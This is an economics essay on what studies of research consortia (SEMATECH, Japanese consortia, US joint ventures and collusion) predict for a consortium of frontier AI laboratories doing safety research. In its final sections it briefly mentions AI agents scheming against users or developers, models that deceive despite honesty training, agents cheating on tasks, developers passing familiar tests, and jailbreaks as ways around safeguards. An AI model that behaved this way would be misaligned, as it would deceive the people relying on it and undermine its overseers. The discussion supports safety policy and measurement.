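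Investors seem to have expected some benefit to non-members. In Horrigan's study of share prices, some non-members' shares rose after SEMATECH's technical announcements, which Flamm and Wang consider consistent with significant spillovers. A competitor's shares can also rise if investors expect members to restrict output and push up prices, but a technical advance would give them little reason to expect that. The finding is tentative, and Flamm and Wang describe the benefit to non-members as modest. If non-members did benefit, and cancelled research because SEMATECH had already done it, then members saved more than Irwin and Klenow estimated.

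Branstetter and Sakakibara found that in Japan, non-members' patents in the fields that consortia targeted more than doubled within eight years of a consortium's start. Knowledge leaking from the consortia may explain some of this growth, but non-members' patents were already 10% higher in the first year, when the consortia had hardly produced anything to leak, so the fields may have been growing anyway. A comparison with similar fields that no consortium targeted would help separate the two explanations. If leaks raised non-members' patents by 5%, members, who gained about 5% more than non-members, gained about 10% in total.

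Customers can gain even if they learn nothing about the research. Suppose a supplier improves a component so that it saves a carmaker 100 yen per car, but competition keeps the supplier from raising the price by more than 40 yen. The carmaker keeps the other 60 yen, which a study of the supplier would not count. Economists call this gain a rent spillover. It differs from a leak of knowledge because the customer pays for the component, though less than its full value.

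Nishimura and Okamuro (2013), in *Knowledge and rent spillovers through government-sponsored R&D consortia*, looked for such gains in a Japanese programme for regional consortia of firms, universities and public institutes. They identified 485 manufacturers that were among the three largest customers of at least one of the 584 other manufacturers that took part between 2004 and 2008. They then matched each customer with a firm of similar size, age, industry, profitability and research intensity that was not one of these customers.

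In 2007, customers' sales grew 3.8 percentage points faster than those of the matched firms, and their labour productivity grew 7.6 points faster. Members outpaced their own matched firms by similar margins, 3.2 and 7.3 points. Only members with up to 300 employees clearly benefited, whereas among customers the larger firms benefited more consistently, perhaps because they could bargain for low prices. Nishimura and Okamuro found almost no effect on the customers' own customers.

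They also compared the benefits with the cost for 273 consortia, which had received 20.9 billion yen in grants. They estimate that the consortia added 7.1 billion yen of value at member firms and 162 billion yen at customers. By these estimates, the benefits to members alone were less than the programme's cost, but the total benefits, including those to customers, were about eight times the cost.

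The estimated gain to customers is too large to believe. It comes to about 780 million yen per customer per year, ten times the average consortium's grant, and is attributed to a small supplier improving its product. By the ministry's own count, only 24% of the projects had led to something commercial. If only the customers of those projects benefited, their productivity growth would have had to be about 32 percentage points higher to produce the estimated average. Customers that bought from several participants should have gained the most, but the estimates for them are mostly not statistically significant.

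A more likely explanation is that well-run manufacturers choose innovative suppliers. Nishimura and Okamuro had no data on the matched firms' suppliers, so they had to assume those suppliers were similar. Their results still make it plausible that customers received part of the benefit, as Horrigan's results did for companies that used chips in their own products.

### Firms left outside

According to Irwin and Klenow, Linda Cohen argued in 1994 that a consortium covering only part of an industry harms the firms it leaves out, and that joint ventures with government support favour research whose benefits members can keep over research that is useful to everyone.

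Non-members can lose even when a lot of knowledge leaks to them. In a three-firm version of the earlier two-firm model, where all three sell the same product, two firms form a consortium and each lowers its unit cost by $3. If half of this reduction leaks to the third firm, its unit cost falls by $1.50. But competition lowers the price by $1.88, so the third firm earns 38 cents less per unit and sells fewer units. It gains only if more than two thirds of the members' cost reduction leaks to it. With k members the threshold is k/(k + 1), or 93% for a consortium of 14.

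The threshold is so high because the model assumes that all firms make identical products. Many chip makers outside SEMATECH made specialised chips or simple devices, so they had less to fear from stronger members. Customers in the example also gain from the lower price. When an outsider loses sales to competitors that have become more efficient, that is ordinary competition and usually good for society. The loss is harder to defend if taxpayers paid for the improvement and the outsider had no real chance to join.

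Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small chip makers said they could not afford SEMATECH's dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more in Texas. The minimum dues were $1 million, or 5% of sales for a firm that sold $20 million of chips a year. If these companies had joined, they might also have had little say in the research agenda. SEMATECH admitted only American-owned firms, and it turned away NEC, which had a factory in the United States, and Hitachi's American subsidiary.

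Non-members and equipment makers also criticized the rule that gave members a year's exclusive use of new machines. The harm from this rule depends on whether suppliers would have developed the machines without SEMATECH. If they would have, the rule delayed non-members' access by a year, but if not, non-members gained access after a year to machines they would never otherwise have had.

Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, doubted that political support for such programmes would last, because successful programmes create losers, who then oppose them. They also observed that the government, aiming to beat foreign competitors, had put research results in private hands instead of the public sector, where foreign firms could more easily use them. Such a policy can also keep results from domestic non-members.

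The argument that consortia can harm non-members is sound, but the evidence that SEMATECH did so is mostly complaints. A company whose competitors received a subsidy when it did not would complain whether or not it lost customers. Horrigan's finding is evidence against such harm, but it concerns technical announcements and does not rule out harm that investors had expected since SEMATECH was founded.

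### How joint research could help firms collude

Firms collude when they agree, openly or tacitly, to restrict output or keep prices high. These agreements tend to break down because each firm can gain by undercutting the others. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) reviews several ways in which joint research could make such agreements last.

Joint research can give firms another way to punish a partner that breaks a price agreement. Suppose a firm would gain $5 million by undercutting its partners and lose $3 million when they retaliated with lower prices. It would still profit by $2 million, so it would undercut them. If the partners could also end a joint project worth $4 million to the firm, its losses would rise to $7 million and undercutting would no longer be profitable. Sharing results also makes members' costs more alike, which makes it easier for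 them to agree on a price. A firm may also join a venture to signal that it is willing to cooperate in other ways.

Other theorists disagree. Lambertini, Poddar and Sasaki (2002) found that collusion can become less stable if firms develop a product together. In a laboratory experiment, however, Suetens (2008) found that cooperation on research made it easier for participants to collude on prices.

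### What the 1984 Act changed

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to help American firms compete, particularly with Japanese ones. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the firms' reasons. The Act requires courts to judge joint research under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition.

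Firms get further protection if they notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of their venture. Anyone who wins an antitrust suit over the venture can then collect only actual damages and legal costs, instead of the usual triple damages. The protection covers only the activities the firms disclosed, so the Act did not make price-fixing legal.

Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*, American firms formed 575 research joint ventures between 1985 and 1994, but they registered only three joint production ventures in the first years after the 1993 extension.

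### Market shares

The registrations gave economists a list of ventures and their members, which Duso and colleagues used to test for collusion. They reasoned that firms whose costs fall will sell more and gain market share, while firms that restrict their output will lose share to non-members. Suppose ten firms each sell 10 units. Four of them collude and cut their sales to 8 units each, and the other six respond by selling 11 each. Total sales fall from 100 to 98, so the price rises, and the colluding firms' share falls from 40% to about 33%. The non-members gain here because customers pay more, so a gain to non-members does not always mean that a venture is beneficial overall.

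Duso and colleagues began with 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999, and matched 1,013 participants to the accounts of listed companies. They compared these firms' market shares with those of others in the same industries from 1986 to 1999. Their regression controls for a firm's market share the year before, its research spending and its permanent characteristics. To deal with selection, they used instruments for participation, including firms' earlier patents and size.

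They also counted how many competitors each firm met across all its ventures, because many firms belonged to several. In 1999 Chevron met no more than 5 of its 31 competitors in any one venture, but 9 in total. The table shows the combined effect of participation over three years:

| Participation | Effect on market share (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | 0.2 | 0.6 |
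| Ventures without competitors | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Ventures with competitors | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Small network of competitors | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Medium network of competitors | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Large network of competitors | −2.8 | 1.4 |

The average venture had no clear effect on market share, even when it included competitors. Only firms in large networks, which included 39% of their competitors on average, clearly lost market share. In a further regression, Duso and colleagues estimated that the losses begin once a network includes about 18% of a firm's competitors. Of the 678 firms that had joined ventures with competitors, 198 had crossed that threshold at some point. The published version, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), kept the conclusion about large networks.

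The size of the effect is doubtful. In the regression for large networks, 91% of any change in market share carries over into the next year, so a firm that stayed in such a network would eventually lose 2.8/(1 − 0.91), or more than 30 percentage points, although these firms had an average share of only 16%.

### Other reasons for losing market share

A firm in a large network could also lose market share because managing so many partners is expensive. Duso and colleagues checked this by looking at large networks of firms that do not compete. These firms gained 3.7 points of market share, so network size alone does not seem to cause the loss.

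But rivals that collaborate have problems that other partners do not. Majewski notes that they may shirk or secretly take each other's technology. Adams and Link, who blame rivalry for the low revenue of American joint ventures, also report commercial delays and lost intellectual property. Such a venture could leave its members worse off than outsiders even if its members never discussed prices.

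Firms may also join ventures because they are already losing market share, as American chip makers were when they founded SEMATECH. The regression controls for a firm's permanent weaknesses, but not necessarily for new ones. One of the largest networks was in computers, where 16 of 34 firms were above the threshold in 1991. If established computer makers formed ventures while losing customers to newer companies, their falling market share would look like collusion. Price data, which Duso and colleagues did not have, would help distinguish these explanations, because prices should rise if firms collude but not if they merely fall behind.

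Other evidence on semiconductors is more reassuring. Gugler and Siebert (2007), cited by Duso and colleagues, found that research ventures raised chip makers' market shares by about half a percentage point.

### Firms' response to a crackdown on cartels

In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2022), Sovinsky uses changes in Justice Department policy, rather than market shares, to test for collusion. The changes made it more attractive to confess. From 1993, the first company to report a cartel automatically escaped criminal charges if no investigation had begun, and its cooperating staff were protected too. In 1994 the department offered similar terms to individuals who came forward on their own. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

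In a later case, Micron, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida fixed the price of memory chips. Micron asked for amnesty and paid no criminal fine, while the other four paid more than $732 million. Sovinsky notes that these companies had taken part in joint research ventures, including SEMATECH. That does not show that they used the ventures to fix prices, and Micron had left SEMATECH in 1992.

The new policy made collusion riskier but did not change the technical benefits of joint research. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the policy should not have affected how often they joined. Sovinsky tested this with data on ventures from 1986 to 2001 in three industries where companies had faced antitrust cases. She estimated each firm's probability of joining each available venture, accounting for the firm's size, finances and expected change in research spending.

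After the policy changed, the probability of joining a research consortium fell by an average of 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among oil refiners. The estimates varied widely with the market definition, from 21% to 90% for computers and semiconductors.

The policy applied to every firm at once, so these averages may include the effects of other changes at about the same time. Sovinsky mentions the internet boom and the reorganisation of the telephone industry as possibilities. Telecommunications firms responded to the 1993 changes, but the others responded only after the 1994 offer to individuals. Extending the 1984 Act to joint production should have encouraged more ventures and so worked against her finding, but it probably made little difference because so few production ventures were registered.

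Her comparison between ventures is more convincing. In the computer industry, the policy generally discouraged firms most from joining ventures whose members already had a large market share. Such ventures would be the most useful for collusion, and a general decline in joint research would not obviously affect them more than others.

However, innocent firms might also have avoided research ventures. A company that has never discussed prices may still worry about meeting its main competitors regularly once any participant can escape punishment by accusing the rest. Part of the fall in joining could therefore be due to caution, and firms may have given up some useful research as a result. Sovinsky's results are good evidence that antitrust risk affects which ventures firms join, but weaker evidence that the ventures raised prices.

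## What the evidence predicts for an AI safety consortium

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. The companies that build the most advanced systems, known as frontier laboratories, compete fiercely but face many of the same safety problems. So far they have mostly exchanged information and paid outsiders to do research, and nobody has estimated the effects. Predictions about a full research consortium therefore have to rely on economists' studies of chip makers, Japanese manufacturers and European firms.

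### What laboratories do together in 2026

The closest thing to an AI safety consortium is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of the six people on its board work in policy or public affairs. The Forum had revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). SEMATECH, by contrast, had about $200 million a year and borrowed more than 200 employees from its members.

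Four members and several philanthropic donors have put $12 million into an AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and $5.2 million to 11 more in November 2025. One recipient, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of whether AI models can help solve practical problems in virus research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that another, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users or developers. Any laboratory could use such tools, so paying for them once may prevent duplication. But the money goes to independent researchers, and the members' own scientists may learn little more from the work than anyone else who reads the results.

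The members have also developed a few things together, such as a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible ways around a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much dangerous capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. The Forum has yet to establish whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores.

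In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation. This was joint research in the full sense, but it covered only models the companies had already released (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The Information reported that the two companies also came close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI (*OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*).

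The US government's consortium is much larger and looser. NIST announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 the agency renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption. Its six task groups work on projects including draft testing standards, templates for documenting models, and evaluation methods for chemical and biological security. Members sign research agreements and contribute expertise, products, data or models, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. They do joint research on how to measure AI systems, though much of it resembles the work of a standards body. There is little evidence of results yet, because NIST expected activities to resume in earnest only in August 2026.

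The laboratories' other arrangements are for exchanging information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum has used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models handle dangerous requests. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements but gives no figures.

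In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents. They did not set up a research budget, and of the Forum's six members, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks teeth.

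Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists the body's planned functions, which include accrediting auditors, setting rules for reporting incidents and supporting outside tests of models before release, but not joint research.

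### Two predictions

If the sharing hypothesis is right, laboratories in a consortium would gain the same safety knowledge for less money, and total safety spending might fall. If the commitment hypothesis is right, spending should rise, because laboratories would fund work that each would otherwise leave to the others.

Suppose five laboratories each spend 100 a year on safety, 20 of it on identical work. If they do that work once and share the cost, each pays 4 for it instead of 20, and their total spending falls from 500 to 420. They have learned nothing new, so safety improves only if they spend the 80 they saved on more safety work.

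| Arrangement | Each laboratory's spending | Total spending | Each laboratory's effective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consortium | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Identical work done once, savings kept | 84 | 420 | 100 |
| Identical work done once, savings spent on separate safety work | 100 | 500 | 116 |
| Identical work done once, savings spent on joint safety work | 100 | 500 | 180 |
| Identical work done once, plus a new joint study costing 60 | 96 | 480 | 160 |

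The table assumes that every laboratory can use all of the joint results. In the last row, the new study is worth 25 to each laboratory. None would pay 60 for it alone, but together they gain 125. Total spending is still 4% lower than without a consortium, even though each laboratory has 60% more research to draw on. An outsider could therefore infer very little from a fall in safety spending.

It is uncertain whether laboratories would spend their savings on more safety research. Three of the five SEMATECH members that answered Irwin and Klenow's questions paid their dues out of a fixed research budget, so any savings presumably stayed in research. A laboratory with a fixed safety budget might likewise keep its savings in safety research. But a laboratory racing to release its next model could move the spare researchers and computing power to that model. In that case, a consortium that only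 ended duplication would speed up AI development without adding any safety knowledge.

The theory of joint research also suggests a problem with the Forum's current arrangement. In Katz's model, research tends to fall when firms share more results without sharing the costs. The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks, but each decides how much to spend on finding them, so a member can benefit from its rivals' searches while doing little itself. The effect is probably small for now, because each company must still test its own models and needs skilled staff to use what the others send. If members began exchanging most of their safety research, free-riding could become serious, and they might need joint budgets to prevent it.

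### Which findings on design carry over

The firmest finding about the design of Japanese consortia was that firms obtained more patents when their technology resembled their partners'. This favours a consortium of frontier laboratories, which all train large models in broadly similar ways. But this is an analogy, since nobody has measured how much these laboratories learn from each other. The only direct evidence is the Forum's own report that members have used each other's information. Based on similarity alone, the Forum, which admits only companies able to develop or deploy frontier models, should find joint technical work easier than the NIST consortium, which has hundreds of varied members.

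Frontier laboratories also sell similar products to the same customers, which is weakly unfavourable for a consortium. This is again an argument by analogy, and it is weaker than the previous one because the Japanese estimates of the harm from rivalry were imprecise and changed sign in one sample.

There is some direct evidence that rivalry affects how the laboratories cooperate, but not that it affects how well they cooperate. Majewski found that close rivals in small ventures tended to hire outsiders to do their joint research. The Forum's members likewise pay outsiders through the AI Safety Fund. How much rivalry matters probably depends on whether safety affects which products customers choose. A company loses little by giving competitors a method that customers never notice. But if businesses choose the AI agent least likely to delete their files, a method that prevents such deletions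 is a competitive advantage.

Members of Japanese consortia also obtained more patents when the research was more basic. By analogy, a safety consortium should do best on questions far from any product, such as why a model trained to be honest sometimes deceives people. But most of the laboratories' joint work so far is applied: tests for dangerous abilities, collections of jailbreaks and a scale for rating them. The Japanese result also comes from only 53 consortia and relies on answers managers gave after most of the work was over.

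### How far the analogy holds

Most of the benefits of safety research go to the public, which limits what even a well-run consortium can do. It can stop members from free-riding on each other, but it cannot make them count benefits to outsiders. Suppose a study costs 60 and is worth 8 to each of the five laboratories and 500 to everyone else. The laboratories would turn it down because together they would gain only 40.

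A public subsidy could close the gap, and in this example just over 20 would be enough for the laboratories to go ahead. If Irwin and Klenow were right that SEMATECH's members mainly avoided duplicating work, the case for a subsidy is therefore stronger here than it was for SEMATECH. Legal liability could have a similar effect, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has more to gain from preventing it. Governments that signed the Paris Call recognised a need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, but they did not settle the rules.

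Laboratories already publish much of their safety research, so rivals don't need a consortium to avoid repeating it. In the five-laboratory example, publication would reduce the 20 of identical work, leaving less for a consortium to save. A consortium is most useful for findings that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, such as jailbreaks that criminals could use, tests of unreleased models or details of an embarrassing failure. The Forum's agreement covers some of this information.

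Some safety methods also improve products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method, and it became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Laboratories do not need a consortium to fund work like this, and they may be reluctant to share it. The Forum tries to prevent commercial use of what members exchange. For instance, members may use it in training only to fix known safety gaps, but it would be hard to check whether the same training also made a model easier to sell.

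Repeating work can also be more valuable in safety than in chip-making. Suppose each of the five laboratories writes its own test for a dangerous ability, and each test has a 30% chance of missing it. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss the ability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, and a laboratory that finds it can warn the others. If they rely on one joint test of the same quality, the chance is 30%. A joint test with more funding might be better, but any flaw in it would affect every laboratory at once. Laboratories could reduce this risk by sharing their separately written tests, which the Forum's agreement appears to allow.

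Research cycles are also far shorter in AI. Branstetter and Sakakibara followed members' patents for up to 15 years, and one SEMATECH member expected to start using many of the consortium's results only in its fourth year. AI developers release new models within months. The AI Safety Fund invited proposals in late 2024 and awarded the grants in November 2025, after the laboratories had released newer models. A consortium that took as long to organise as SEMATECH did might solve problems that no longer mattered. But members can start using a new jailbreak collection the day they receive it, whereas chip makers had to install new machines.

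### The case for and against

The main argument for a consortium is that competition pushes laboratories to neglect safety. A laboratory that takes extra time to test a model may lose customers to one that does not, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to be careful. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that working together would give each laboratory a stake in the others' safety. Joint testing could also reveal problems that one laboratory would miss, reports of near misses could stop others from making the same mistakes, and pooled computing power could help smaller laboratories run expensive tests.

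Felstead welcomes the Forum but thinks direct agreements between laboratories could go further, with binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. The history of research consortia offers some support for the hands-on exchange, since five of the seven SEMATECH members that GAO interviewed thought personal contact was the most effective way to transfer technology. But studies of consortia measured research spending, patents and productivity. None examined whether joint research made rivals more careful, so they do not test his argument about racing.

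A consortium could also harm competition. Duso and colleagues found that firms in American research ventures began to lose market share once their networks included about 18% of their competitors, which could be a sign of collusion. The Forum includes several of the largest frontier laboratories, so it probably exceeds that level for most members. But the evidence of collusion was weak, and the Forum's activities are much narrower than those of many ventures in the study.

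Outsiders could suffer even without collusion. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the planned standards body would become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers who release their models openly. Small chip makers complained about SEMATECH for similar reasons. A safety standard may be justified despite this drawback if it prevents serious harm, but established companies also benefit from standards that newcomers cannot afford to meet.

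Another objection is that a consortium may reassure people more than it protects them. One person who had worked with the Forum thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation. With $3 million a year, the Forum is too small to replace either government oversight or the laboratories' own research. If legislators treated it as a substitute, the public could end up less safe even if the members' safety work improved a little.

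### Antitrust proposals

Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify for the lenient treatment that the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gives to joint research.

The hardest case is a coordinated pause, in which laboratories agree to stop developing a type of model when tests find a dangerous ability, and to resume once they have made it safe. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful form of cooperation, but it is also an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which the 1984 Act does not protect. A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. OpenAI says that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building an AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would need the rival's consent to help, and a court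 might treat the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

Felstead suggests that Congress amend the Act to allow restrictions that respond to specific dangers, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidelines that explicitly protect safety research. Laboratories could also ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a particular plan before starting it.

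OpenAI does not think it needs an antitrust exemption for its current work with Anthropic and Google, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). This casts doubt on antitrust law as the reason the laboratories do so little joint research. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 evaluation to released models because they feared regulators, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain that limit equally well. Fear of regulators may still be real in other cases, since Sovinsky's study suggests that companies avoid joint ventures when antitrust risk rises, and some of those companies may have been innocent.

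Clearer guidelines for joint research would therefore have few drawbacks and might help. An exemption for pauses is riskier, because laboratories could use it to delay expensive research that none of them wanted to do, or to hold back a competitor that was about to overtake them. Felstead's proposed limits would reduce this risk, especially if an independent body had to confirm that a model had the dangerous ability.

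### What researchers could measure

Patents would be a poor measure of a safety consortium's success. Laboratories publish many of their safety results without patenting them, and a patent on a safety method does not show that any system became safer. Researchers would need other measures and should begin collecting them before the consortium starts.

Members could report their safety spending, listing contributions to joint work separately so that researchers could see what members did with any money the joint work saved them. They would first have to agree on what counts as safety spending. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably may be making it both safer and easier to sell, and a company that wanted to look responsible could count the engineer's whole salary as safety spending. Computing power used for safety experiments may be easier to verify than spending.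 Neither measure would show whether members learned anything, because both measure inputs.

Counting repeated experiments would measure duplication much more directly than the SEMATECH regressions did. An independent auditor could compare members' confidential lists of experiments from before and after the consortium began, without revealing one company's plans to another. If the five hypothetical laboratories stopped repeating the same work and started experiments that none had planned before, both hypotheses would have some support. The auditor would have to distinguish accidental repetition from deliberate replication.

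Researchers could also track how quickly members adopt shared methods, for example by recording how long the others take to block a jailbreak after one member finds it. The Forum's six members are too few for a precise comparison between companies, but it may handle hundreds of jailbreaks. It could use its rating scale to help select less dangerous ones, for which a short delay would do little harm, then send each to members in random order and see whether those who receive it earlier also block it sooner. This would be close to the random assignment that economists have rarely had when studying consortia, though it would show only whether exchanging information works, not whether joint research does.

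Independent tests of AI systems come closest to measuring what the public cares about. For example, an outside tester could measure how often each company's AI agents cheat on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose one Forum member's agent cheats in 2% of runs, while a non-member's agent cheats in 40%.

That difference can't be credited to the Forum, because the Forum requires new members to have a record of safety. They should therefore do better than non-members even if membership achieves nothing. Models from the same company may also differ. If the member in this example had a second model that cheated in 50% of runs, the member would look much better or somewhat worse than the outside developer, depending on which model one chose.

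A fairer test would follow similar models from each company over several years and compare how results changed when a company joined. Developers may learn to pass a familiar test without making their systems safer in general, so testers would need to keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly.
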